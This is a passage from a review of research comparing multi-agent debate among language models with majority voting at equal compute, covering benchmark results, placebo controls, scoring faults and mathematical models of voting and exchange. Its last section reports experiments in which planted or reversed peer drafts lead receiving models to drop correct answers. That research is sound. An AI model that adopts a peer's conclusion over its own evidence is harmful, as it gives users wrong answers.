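| Mean | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

The vote scored 3.1 points higher than debate on average with both models, while using a fraction of the computation. With Llama, the vote scored higher on five of the seven tests. With Qwen, its whole lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K, and debate scored an average of 1.3 points higher on the other five tests. That small lead doesn't show that exchange helps, because a vote given as much computation as the debate might have matched it.

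Longer debates scored lower. Qwen's mean score fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. Schemes in which one central copy of the model combined the other copies' answers scored lowest.

Choi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, where debate scored 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. The model's single answers scored only 75.7%, well below the 87.1% of the much smaller Qwen model. This unexpected gap suggests a problem with answer formats or marking, which voting and debate may both have hidden.

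The researchers explained the results with a theorem that debate, under certain assumptions, leaves a model's expected accuracy unchanged. They then tried two ways of steering the debate towards correct answers. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each copy adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised Qwen's two-round mean to about 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. When the researchers used the answer key to freeze each copy's answer once it was correct, the mean rose to about 83% after five rounds. The debates therefore produced many corrections, but the copies could not reliably identify which answers to keep.

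### A test of 23 small models

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether these results hold across many models. They used 23 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, arguing that small models still make enough mistakes for debate to correct. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent answers. Each score in the table is an average over the 23 models, with 100 questions per test.

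| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on three of the four tests. The only difference between debate and the vote that was too large to be explained by chance was on CommonsenseQA, where the vote won by 2.3 points. The vote used the same number of answers as the debate but less than a third of the total tokens. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed level through five rounds.

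Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that can make debate look worse than it is. A debate's transcript grows every round, and when models reason at length, it can fill the maximum input the software allows. The model then has no room to write and returns an empty answer, which the marking program counts as wrong. In the first version of their results, this made debate trail the vote by 1.84 points on average. After they reran the affected debates with more room, the gap was 0.06 points. Any study that finds a loss from debate among long-reasoning models needs to rule out such empty answers as the cause.

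### PACE's audit and experiment

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies, including those by Smit and colleagues and Choi and colleagues. Many of the configurations organized several model calls in ways other than debate. On average, the 516 configurations scored 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines, and 74% did not beat them. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but 53 of these were no longer wins against a sampled baseline.

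The average difference does not reliably show how often exchange helps, because six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Results also varied with who ran the test, as when one method beat the baselines by 8.9 points in its designers' paper but trailed them by 2.4 points in a later audit. The statistical model's predicted range for a new study included both gains and losses.

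Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment matched tokens more carefully. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered each of 250 MMLU-Pro questions 16 times. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used these samples to plot voting accuracy against tokens, then compared each scheme with voting at the same number of tokens.

| Scheme | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Vote over 16 | 58.1% | 13,982 |
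| Debate, five copies, three rounds | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Debate with unrelated messages | 55.0% | 19,144 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |

Debate scored 1.5 points below the curve, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 points above. This rules out a large advantage for debate on these questions, but not a small gain or a moderate loss. A vote over the five first-round answers would have scored 0.8 points lower than the full debate and used 78% fewer tokens.

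The debate with unrelated messages serves as a placebo, in which the copies read text from other questions, cut or repeated to match the length of the real messages. It scored only 1.7 points less than the real debate, so most of the 16-point gain over one answer did not depend on what the peers had written. Some of that gain came from formatting, since the marking program found no usable answer in 16% of the single answers and 4% of the debate's answers.

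### One long trace with the same thinking budget

A single model can also use extra computing to think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one model with several kinds of team, all given the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens written before a final answer. In its version of debate, two models answered and criticized each other, and another call gave the final answer. The questions required combining several facts about the world.

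With 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single model 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela note that neither had room for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

The budgets were not always equal in practice. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, the researchers could request a budget but not enforce it, and a single call often showed much less thinking than requested. Teams, which made several calls, showed more thinking. This may help explain why, with a 500-token budget, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% on one of the two question sets, compared with 60.0% for the single model.

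Tran and Kiela also argue on theoretical grounds that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material the sender used to write it. A single model that had all the material and used it perfectly would therefore gain nothing from the message. Real models overlook things, especially in long or cluttered inputs, and the argument does not rule out that teams could help in those cases.

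### Results that favour exchange

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that debate and synthesis did better than voting when the methods used comparable amounts of computing. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and measured compute by estimated run time, including the time needed to move the model's weights through memory. The table shows the best setting for each method, up to about 20 times the compute used for one answer.

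| Method | Best setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | Ten samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | Four copies, two rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five copies, four layers | 71.4% |

Mixture-of-agents is a form of synthesis from attempts. Several copies answer the question, and each copy in the next layer reads all those answers and writes a new one. After the last layer, a single call produces the final answer.

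The way computation is measured helps explain why this result differs from the others. By PACE's formula, a debate among four copies over two rounds uses as many tokens as about 18 samples when r is 0.8. In time, the debate is equivalent to closer to ten samples, because reading is fast. However, more samples might not have made the vote more accurate, since its accuracy levelled off at around ten.

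In the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, each copy had its own context, so reading did not reduce the space left for reasoning. In *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026), reading and reasoning shared one fixed allowance, and voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings.

Chance may also have affected these results. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, which is larger than debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote and about the same as mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead. Picking the best of many settings can also exaggerate a method's score. In a simulation for PACE in which no multi-agent design was truly better, choosing the best of 20 without accounting for the search produced a false win 25% of the time. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that similar patterns appeared across neighbouring settings and on a second benchmark, which makes pure luck less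 likely.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a result between these extremes. Debate did only slightly better than voting on average, because its losses on many questions offset most of its wins on others.

The evidence on mixture-of-agents is contradictory. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, it scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely negative. The conflicting results may be partly due to different baselines. With Llama 8B, mixture-of-agents scored almost the same in both studies (50.8% and 51.2%), but the vote reached 58.1% in one, while no method using the 8B model reached 53% in the other.

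Training for synthesis may matter more than the layout. The PaCoRe model, which beat a vote on HMMT using nearly the same number of tokens, had this training, but the models in the two mixture-of-agents tests did not.

### Teams of different models

Different models should make different mistakes, which helps both debate and voting. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same mix of models for both methods. Ferreira and colleagues did this for 80 teams of three models on four tests. Debate scored 88.4%, and a vote over nine answers from the same models scored 89.4%. The difference was again about one point on a second set of questions.

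Mixing models helped some of the weaker teams. In 19 cases, a team's debate beat its best member working alone by at least ten points. The average improvement in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote. ReConcile does not report a vote over its three models using the debate's full computing budget.

Debate did better in larger teams. With five debaters drawn from four models, so that one model appeared twice, it did about as well as a vote over 15 answers. When the repeated model was the weakest of the four, debate scored 2.8 points higher than the vote on MMLU, its only significant win among the mixed teams.

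Combining models that make different errors does not guarantee a more accurate vote either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined answers from Llama 8B and Qwen 7B and found that their errors were much less correlated than those of one model, but the mixed vote was only 0.3 points more accurate. Adding weak models can also lower the score. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a mixture-of-agents scored 70.1% with three 70B models and 67.5% with three 70B and two 8B models.

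Assigning personas to copies of one model is an easier way to create variety, but the results are worse. In the 23-model test, personas lowered debate's mean score from 84.4% to 81.9%. Choi and colleagues found one exception on professional medicine, where a debate among copies with roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2%, against 82.4% for a vote.

### When each model holds different evidence

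In all these tests, every model received the same question and facts, so a peer could offer a better argument but no new evidence. The case for exchange is stronger when each model has information the others lack, because voting cannot combine that information.

Psychologists study this situation in human groups with a task called a hidden profile. Each person's evidence favours the wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when the group pools what it knows. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built 200 such puzzles, each with four candidates and ten equally important criteria. All five copies of the Llama model saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. The other six together made a different candidate the best, but each copy saw only two of them.

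| Scheme | Accuracy | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote over five partial views | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers from partial views | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with partial views | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate with partial views | 24.8% | 34,819 |

Debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 points with nearly the same compute. The vote did badly because most partial views point to the decoy, and extra votes strengthen that majority. But debate still scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and below the placebo, in which copies read messages from other puzzles. The gap between debate and the placebo could be due to chance. The placebo also used 48% more tokens, and its messages named the same four candidates.

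The placebo probably did better because it broke up agreement on a wrong answer. When all five copies had chosen the decoy, a copy abandoned it 4.4% of the time in debate and 63% of the time with placebo messages. Switching away from the decoy more or less at random is enough to bring accuracy close to 25%.

The copies also mentioned only 63% of their private criteria in the first round, and all five disclosed everything in only 12 of the 200 puzzles. The debate succeeded in only a third of those 12. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 14 billion parameters, did even worse. It solved all 50 puzzles when it had all the evidence but none by debate, and 94% of its text was private reasoning that was not shared with its peers.

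A small exploratory test was more favorable to debate. Three copies of a model were each given one requirement of a programming task, and a program checked their final code. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than the placebo over 80 tasks, but the interval included zero (−1.3 to 18.8 points).

### Work with no answers to count

Voting only works when a program can tell which answers are the same. Two essays, proofs or research plans are almost never identical, so this low-compute baseline, which does very well on multiple-choice questions, is often unavailable for open-ended work.

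The few tests on such work are hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B summarize news articles and scored the best summary in each round by its overlap with a reference summary. One overlap score rose from 26.9 to 28.3 over three rounds, while the other barely changed. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary is clear or accurate, and the best single model had already scored 27.6 without debate.

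Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists and had other models check each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the article could settle, 54.6% were correct in biographies by one model, 55.6% after debate, and 64.6% in a pool of nine independent biographies. The last figure is not directly equivalent to a vote, because pooling claims from nine texts is a different task from writing one good biography.

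For free-form work, PACE recommends a different baseline, in which one model call reads several independent drafts and writes the final version. This baseline uses the same total number of tokens as the debate. Because it already involves reading other attempts, comparing debate with this baseline can show whether several rounds of debate are better than one synthesis, but not whether exchange is better than none.

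## Mathematical models of voting and exchange

In the equal-compute tests, debate and voting usually scored about the same, and debate was rarely clearly better. Five mathematical results help explain why. Each replaces language models with something much simpler, so it applies only to the extent that real models behave the same way. Examples without a named source use invented numbers.

### How many voters a correlated group is worth

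The case for voting dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above one half, adding voters makes the majority right more often. At p = 0.6, a vote over five answers is right 68.3% of the time and a vote over 11 is right 75.3% of the time. The effect reverses when p is below one half, and at p = 0.4 a vote over five answers is right only 31.7% of the time.

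Choi and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, the chance that a vote picks the right answer approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided voters are more likely to choose that answer than any other. But their proof guarantees little for small groups. If voters choose among four options with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the guarantee only applies above 400 voters. By direct calculation, the right answer already has a 99% chance of winning with that many voters.

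The accuracy needed for a vote to favour the right answer depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Nguyen and colleagues show that accuracy must be above c/(1 + c), where c is the share of wrong answers that go to the most popular wrong option. This threshold is 50% if all the wrong answers are the same, and 10% if they are spread evenly over nine options.

All of this assumes that voters err independently, but copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi both use a standard statistical correction. Give each of n answers a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let the scores have variance σ², and let every pair of scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average score is then

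σ²(1 + ρ(n − 1))/n

With independent answers it would be σ²/n. The n correlated answers are therefore worth

n/(1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones, which is the effective number of voters. Ten copies at ρ = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A hundred copies count as 3.3, and no number of copies can count as more than 1/ρ, which is 3.33.

Nguyen and colleagues approximate the vote by treating the average score as normally distributed. Under this approximation, if each copy is right 60% of the time and gives the most popular wrong answer 20% of the time, ten independent copies would vote correctly 94% of the time. If the copies' scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the figure drops to 79%, and even an unlimited number of copies would reach only 82%.

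The formula can mislead because it does not account for the source of the correlation. Separate samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, so their correlation comes from some questions being harder than others. On a test of two-option questions, a model might get half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, ρ is 0.375, and the approximation predicts about 63% for a very large vote. But such a vote would get nearly all of the easy half right and nearly all of the hard half wrong, and score 50%. A designer needs to know the accuracy on each question to tell whether more voters will help.

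### Why debate can leave average accuracy unchanged

In the theorem that Choi and colleagues used to explain their results, a copy's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A copy with counts of (3, 2) for the right and wrong answers gives the right one with probability 3/5. In each round, it adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own, regardless of how well a peer argued for it.

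Suppose five identical copies start at (3, 2) and all read one another's answers. Each answer is right with probability 0.6, so a copy reads three right answers and two wrong ones on average. That would take it to (6, 4), which is still a 60% belief in the truth. However, any single round can raise or lower that belief.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief in the truth |
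|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 80% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, and later rounds work the same way. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one, whatever has happened so far. A debate can move a particular group towards or away from the truth, but it does not change the copies' expected accuracy.

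The theorem concerns average accuracy, so the accuracy of a vote can still change. In this example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers and 66.7% of the time after one exchange. After the exchange, every copy's answer depends on the same random first-round answers, so the five copies count as fewer than five independent voters. If they had started at (2, 3), the exchange would have raised the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. Real debates can converge much more strongly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, five debating copies agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

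### The condition behind the theorem

The proof assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of all the copies it reads, including itself. The answers it reads are then right exactly as often as its own counts imply. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition because they see the same answers and keep the same counts.

Copies in a ring may not meet this condition, so their individual beliefs can drift. Choi and colleagues give the example of four copies that start at (1, 1), of which only the first answers correctly. The copy opposite it reads three wrong answers, including its own, and its belief drops to 1/5, while the other three are at 2/5. In the next round, the opposite copy's expected belief rises by 5 percentage points and its two neighbours' beliefs fall by 2.5 points each, so the group's average doesn't change.

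Mixing different models does not by itself break the neutrality either. Choi and colleagues show that when different models all read one another and have equal total counts, their pooled belief is again a martingale. Average accuracy changes when some models update less than others. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 50%, and each reads both answers. If the better model has counts of (18, 2) for the right and wrong answers and the weaker one has (1, 1), the weaker model updates more, and their average accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. If the counts are instead (1.8, 0.2) and (10, 10), the better model updates more, and the average falls to 66%.

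### How flat accuracy is in practice

Choi and colleagues tracked the copies' average accuracy over five rounds and called the results "essentially flat". That description fits Qwen2.5-7B on four of the seven tests, where the average moved by about a point or less. The average fell on the other three, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic, from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A steady fall contradicts the theorem, just as a steady rise would.

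The series also seems to begin after the first exchange. The same model's single answers scored 27 points higher than the copies' round 1 average on arithmetic and 10 points higher on GSM8K, so the largest change may have come before the first point in the series. Some of that difference may be due to answers in a format the marking program could not read.

In a closer test on formal logic, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a debate five times and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before that round. They did this at three stages with each of two models. The six differences ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Together, the measurements support the claim that average accuracy does not dependably rise, which is weaker than the theorem.

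### Tilting the updates towards the truth

Choi and colleagues tried majority rules meant to break this neutrality. In the counting example, if each copy adopts the majority answer 30% of the time, its expected accuracy rises from 60% to 62.5%, because the majority of five is right more often than any one copy. For copies that start at (2, 3), the same rule lowers expected accuracy from 40% to 37.5%.

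In the experiments, the rule mainly kept the copies from losing correct answers during debate. After five rounds, voted accuracy on arithmetic was 90.0% with the rule and 67.0% without it. On GSM8K, it was 91.3% with the rule and 83.3% without it. A vote on the copies' first answers still scored higher on both tests than debate with the rule. The rule raised accuracy on formal logic by four points and changed it by a point or less on the other four tests.

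Using the answer key to freeze correct answers raised scores the most, but this is weak evidence that peers helped. In the counting example, a copy that sampled a second answer without peers whenever its first was wrong would be right 84% of the time. With peers, its accuracy would be lower, at 81.6%, because its counts would include its own wrong first answer.

Designers can weight each answer by confidence without an answer key. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the confidence stated with each answer to the tally, instead of adding one. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.4, a copy at (3, 2) that reads five answers has an expected belief in the right answer of 65.5% after one round. If the confidences are reversed, the expected belief is 54.3%.

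Under their theorem, expected belief in the right answer never falls, and sometimes rises, as long as confidence tends to be higher for right answers. The published proof is slightly loose, because expected belief can fall a little if confidence in right answers varies much more than confidence in wrong ones. A larger problem in practice is that language models often state high confidence when they are wrong.

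Zhu and colleagues therefore trained two small models with reinforcement learning. They first rewarded the models for stating confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, that matched whether they were right, and then for giving correct and well-calibrated answers after reading their peers. During this training, the models began to ignore their peers and give only a final answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". Some of the improvement may therefore not have depended on what the peers wrote.

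They also tried starting debates from more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that included as many different answers as possible. The table gives average percentage scores over six benchmarks, with five copies and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
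| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Varied answers, training with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary first answers, training with confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |

Training with confidence clearly improved on ordinary debate and beat the vote by about 1 point for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The vote used five answers from the untrained models, whereas five copies debating for five rounds write 25. The best measure of confidence's effect is the comparison between training with and without it on varied answers, where confidence added about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

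### A theorem that favours debate

Hu et al. (2025; not the *PaCoRe* paper) reach a more favourable conclusion about debate. In their theory, as Yoa and colleagues restate it, every response reflects a hidden concept, such as a correct or mistaken reading of the question. Once the concept is fixed, a response doesn't depend on the earlier discussion. A copy that reads its peers' responses gives more weight to the concepts under which those responses are most probable.

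The theory assumes that at least one first response, the "correct seed", fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. A group with such a response then has higher expected accuracy in the next round than a group without one. Under further conditions, the debate's final answer is also right more often than a vote on the first answers.

Suppose four copies answer 40 and a fifth gives the correct answer, 25. Suppose also that the right and wrong readings of the question start out equally likely, and that each answer of 40 is twice as probable under the wrong reading. The four answers of 40 together make the odds 16 to 1 in favour of the wrong reading. If the fifth copy includes a derivation that is 100 times as probable under the right reading, the odds become 100 to 16 in favour of the right reading, which gives it a probability of 86%, although a vote would still return 40.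 If the fifth copy instead sends a bare answer that is only twice as probable under the right reading, that reading has a probability of 11%.

In the counting theory, by contrast, each answer counts once regardless of how good its argument is, so one answer with a derivation cannot outweigh the answers of four peers. Which theory fits better depends on whether language models give a sound argument more weight than a popular answer.

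The two theorems are compatible because Hu et al. compare groups that contain a good response with groups that don't, while Choi et al. average over both. For example, five copies at (1, 4) each start with a 20% belief in the correct answer. If none of them answers correctly, that belief drops to 10% after a round of counting. If at least one does, the belief rises to 24.9% on average, which keeps the average over both cases at 20%.

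The theory of Hu et al. also treats each response as separate evidence about the concept. After the first round, the copies have read one another's responses and may repeat the same mistake, so four matching answers can provide much less evidence than four answers written independently.

Yoa and colleagues used the theorem to justify debating only when a model seems unsure. Under their assumptions, the gain in accuracy over a single answer is at least the product of the share of questions on which the model is unsure, the chance that its helpers then supply a correct seed, and the rise in accuracy that a seed produces. If these are 30%, 40% and 25 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. But they also assume that the exchange does no harm on average when no helper supplies a seed, which rules out net damage from bad messages.

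### The accuracy above which a round does harm

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's threshold uses only the rates at which answers change. Let b be the chance that a wrong answer becomes right in one round, and h the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. If average accuracy is p, the round changes it by

(1 − p)b − ph

This is negative whenever p is above the threshold

p* = b/(b + h)

If records of unscripted exchanges give a beneficial rate of 18.8% and a harmful rate of 6.9%, the threshold is 0.188/0.257, or about 73%. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 63.4% after one round, and a group that starts at 90% falls to 85.7%. Each further round closes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the threshold, so after five rounds the groups are at 70.2% and 77.0%. For a model that is right 97% of the time, a round raises accuracy only if the beneficial rate is more than 32 times the harmful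 rate.

The formula assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round and don't depend on how many peers are right. If each copy instead sometimes adopts a random peer's answer, this repairs a wrong answer more often and spoils a right one less often as the group's accuracy rises. The two effects then cancel at every accuracy, as in the counting theory, so there is no fixed threshold. Rates measured with one model on one test may therefore give the wrong threshold for another model or test.

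Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends checking the rates against a no-peer control, because a model can produce a threshold without reading anything from its peers. If a model with accuracy p discards its answer and samples a new one, it turns wrong answers right with probability p and right answers wrong with probability 1 − p, so its threshold equals p.

A checker that filters revisions can raise the threshold. With the rates above, a starting accuracy of 90%, and a checker that accepts 90% of beneficial changes, the round raises accuracy if the checker accepts fewer than about 27% of harmful changes. A test that runs a program's code can often meet this limit, but a fair comparison would give the voting baseline the same checker.

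### Why peers with the same prompt add no information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the models receive the same prompt and nothing else, their discussion contains no information about the answer beyond what is in the prompt. Information here means anything that would improve the guess of an ideal reasoner that had already drawn every possible conclusion from the prompt. Each message is computed from the prompt, earlier messages and random choices, and no such computation can add information about the answer. Tran and Kiela's argument for a single long trace relies on the same principle.

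Real models are not ideal reasoners. The question "What are the prime factors of 8,051?" fully determines its answer, so the message "83 × 97" contains no information in this sense. But finding those factors may take a model dozens of trial divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication. A peer's message can therefore save a limited reasoner much work or show it a step it overlooked. Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real model also has gaps in its knowledge, so it may learn a fact from a peer.

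More samples or a longer trace can also make up for limited reasoning. The proposition therefore doesn't predict whether debate or voting will do better with the same number of tokens, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out. It rules out only the explanation that a gain came from the group pooling evidence its members lacked.

That explanation becomes possible when models receive different evidence, even if no single piece is useful by itself. Suppose three models each see one coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. A peer that has run a program or searched a database may also report evidence that was not in the prompt. But the models still have to share the evidence and use it well, which they often failed to do in the hidden-profile puzzles.

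### How reading peers reduces the room to think

Nguyen and colleagues start from a practical limit. If a copy reads and reasons within one fixed number of tokens, everything it reads leaves less room for reasoning. With n copies, the room left to each one is

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

where W is the size of the window, q the length of the question, c a small overhead (not the share of wrong answers above) and m the length of one peer message.

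To find out how much this matters, they cut off a single model's answers at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens and measured its accuracy at each. Accuracy stayed near zero until there was room for a typical solution, rose steeply, and then levelled off. They fitted the curve

accuracy = A · gᵏ/(gᵏ + g₀ᵏ)

in which A is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which the model reaches half of A, and k sets how steep the rise is. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, A was 87.4%, g₀ was 256 tokens and k was 6.9. The table applies this curve to a window of 1,600 tokens, using Nguyen and colleagues' figures of 128 tokens for a question, 64 for overhead and 320 for each peer message.

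| Copies | Room to reason (tokens) | Predicted accuracy of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,408 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 768 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 448 | 85.6% |
| 5 | 128 | 0.7% |

Adding a fifth copy leaves every copy with too little room to finish a solution. Nguyen and colleagues account for this when calculating the best group size. They multiply the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer by the square root of the effective number of voters. Each added copy raises the square root by less and eventually reduces the lead, so when room is short the product can peak at a moderate group size. The best group is smaller when errors are more correlated. With unlimited room the peak disappears, and only correlation limits what more copies can add.

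In this theory, a vote without exchange does at least as well as a debate of the same size unless reading peers raises A. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, since reading uses up room and can help only by raising A. The theory is more useful for calculating how much A must rise to make up for the lost room. In the example, the rise must be more than 1.8 points for four copies, and no possible rise would be enough for five.

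The test covered 980 settings, which combined five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four sets of questions, seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight copies. The vote matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. The vote had a statistically significant lead in 57% of all settings and debate had one in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest. A single copy did at least as well as the whole debating group in 47% of the settings.

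The vote's lead depended heavily on the window. At 1,200 tokens it was 42 points, but it fell to 13.7 when Nguyen and colleagues excluded settings where copies had only the minimum 64 tokens for reasoning. By about 6,000 tokens the lead was under one point. The 93% figure therefore partly reflects how many small windows they tested. Moving the question to the end of the input changed accuracy by less than a point on average, so the losses in small windows did not come from copies losing track of the question.

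The theory also helped choose a group size without running any debates. The sizes it selected scored an average of 1.4 points below the best size for each model and test, compared with 4.1 points below for always using one copy and 26.8 points below for always using the largest group.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured directly whether reading a peer's message raised accuracy when the room to reason stayed the same. Across four combinations of model and test, the effects were small, with accuracy rising in some and falling in others. None of those models had been trained specifically to use peers' messages, so the result may not apply to models that have, such as PaCoRe's.

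The theory no longer predicts a collapse if each copy has a separate allowance for reading. Current models also have far larger context windows than those in the test. But their reasoning traces are longer too, so full attempts can still take up too much of the window, as they did in PaCoRe.

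## Experiments that plant correct and incorrect peer messages

In the mathematical models, the value of an exchange depends on how often messages correct wrong answers and how often they turn right answers into wrong ones. Experimenters can measure both by keeping the question and any supporting evidence fixed, changing only the peer message, and comparing the receiver's answers. LeaP's test with bad beginnings lacked this control.

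### Showing, hiding and reversing one message

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a handoff between two models. The first model drafts an answer with its reasoning. The second model, the receiver, reads this draft along with the question and the evidence needed to answer it, such as the relevant passages or a full description of a database. In the comparison condition, the receiver gets the same prompt with "N/A" in place of the draft.

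The wrong messages contained the kind of errors real peers make, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts and made the mistakes itself. Five receiver models each worked through five benchmarks, giving 25 receiver-benchmark pairs. Four benchmarks contain questions about texts, and the fifth, BIRD, requires writing database queries.

A question counted as solvable for a receiver if the receiver answered it correctly without the draft in at least two of three runs. With the draft, receivers got 297 of 2,667 solvable questions wrong (11.1%). The error rate ranged from 1.5% in the best pair to 32% for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

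These percentages understate the effect of a wrong draft, because they also count questions on which the draft was right. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini as the receiver lost 12 of the 58 questions it got right without a draft (20.7%). Only 17 of those 58 came with a wrong draft, and it lost 11 of them.

The drafts also repaired many answers. The table adds up the results on the four benchmarks for which Gong and colleagues give both counts.

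| Receiver | Right without draft | Spoiled by draft | Wrong without draft | Repaired by draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 361 | 43 | 269 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 | 50 | 242 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 | 175 | 27 |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 | 147 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 | 51 | 133 | 17 |

Reading the drafts raised accuracy for the two weakest receivers and lowered it for the three strongest. A strong receiver has fewer wrong answers to correct, and here it was reading a weaker model's work. Gains and losses nearly cancelled across all pairs, with an average change in accuracy of −0.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to +3.3).

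Gong and colleagues checked 82 answers spoiled by a wrong draft, and in 77 of them (94%) the receiver had repeated the draft's wrong answer rather than making a different error. In one case, the question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the evidence listed a league win in 2005 and a cup win in 2010. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly chose 2010 on its own, but after reading a draft that said 2005, it quoted only the league win and answered 2005.

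To test whether receivers were following the draft's conclusion, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.7-Max, rewrite each draft to reach the opposite verdict, so that correct drafts became incorrect and vice versa. The rewrites kept the format and much of the cited evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Questions | No draft | Original draft | Reversed draft |
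|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA, original draft right | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.0 |
| MuSiQue, original draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |
| MuSiQue, original draft right | 68.2 | 90.3 | 50.9 |

Accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 receiver–benchmark pairs tested. On HotpotQA, planted errors lowered accuracy by 34 points compared with no draft, and natural errors lowered it by 20. The planted errors may have done more damage because a stronger model wrote them and made them more convincing.

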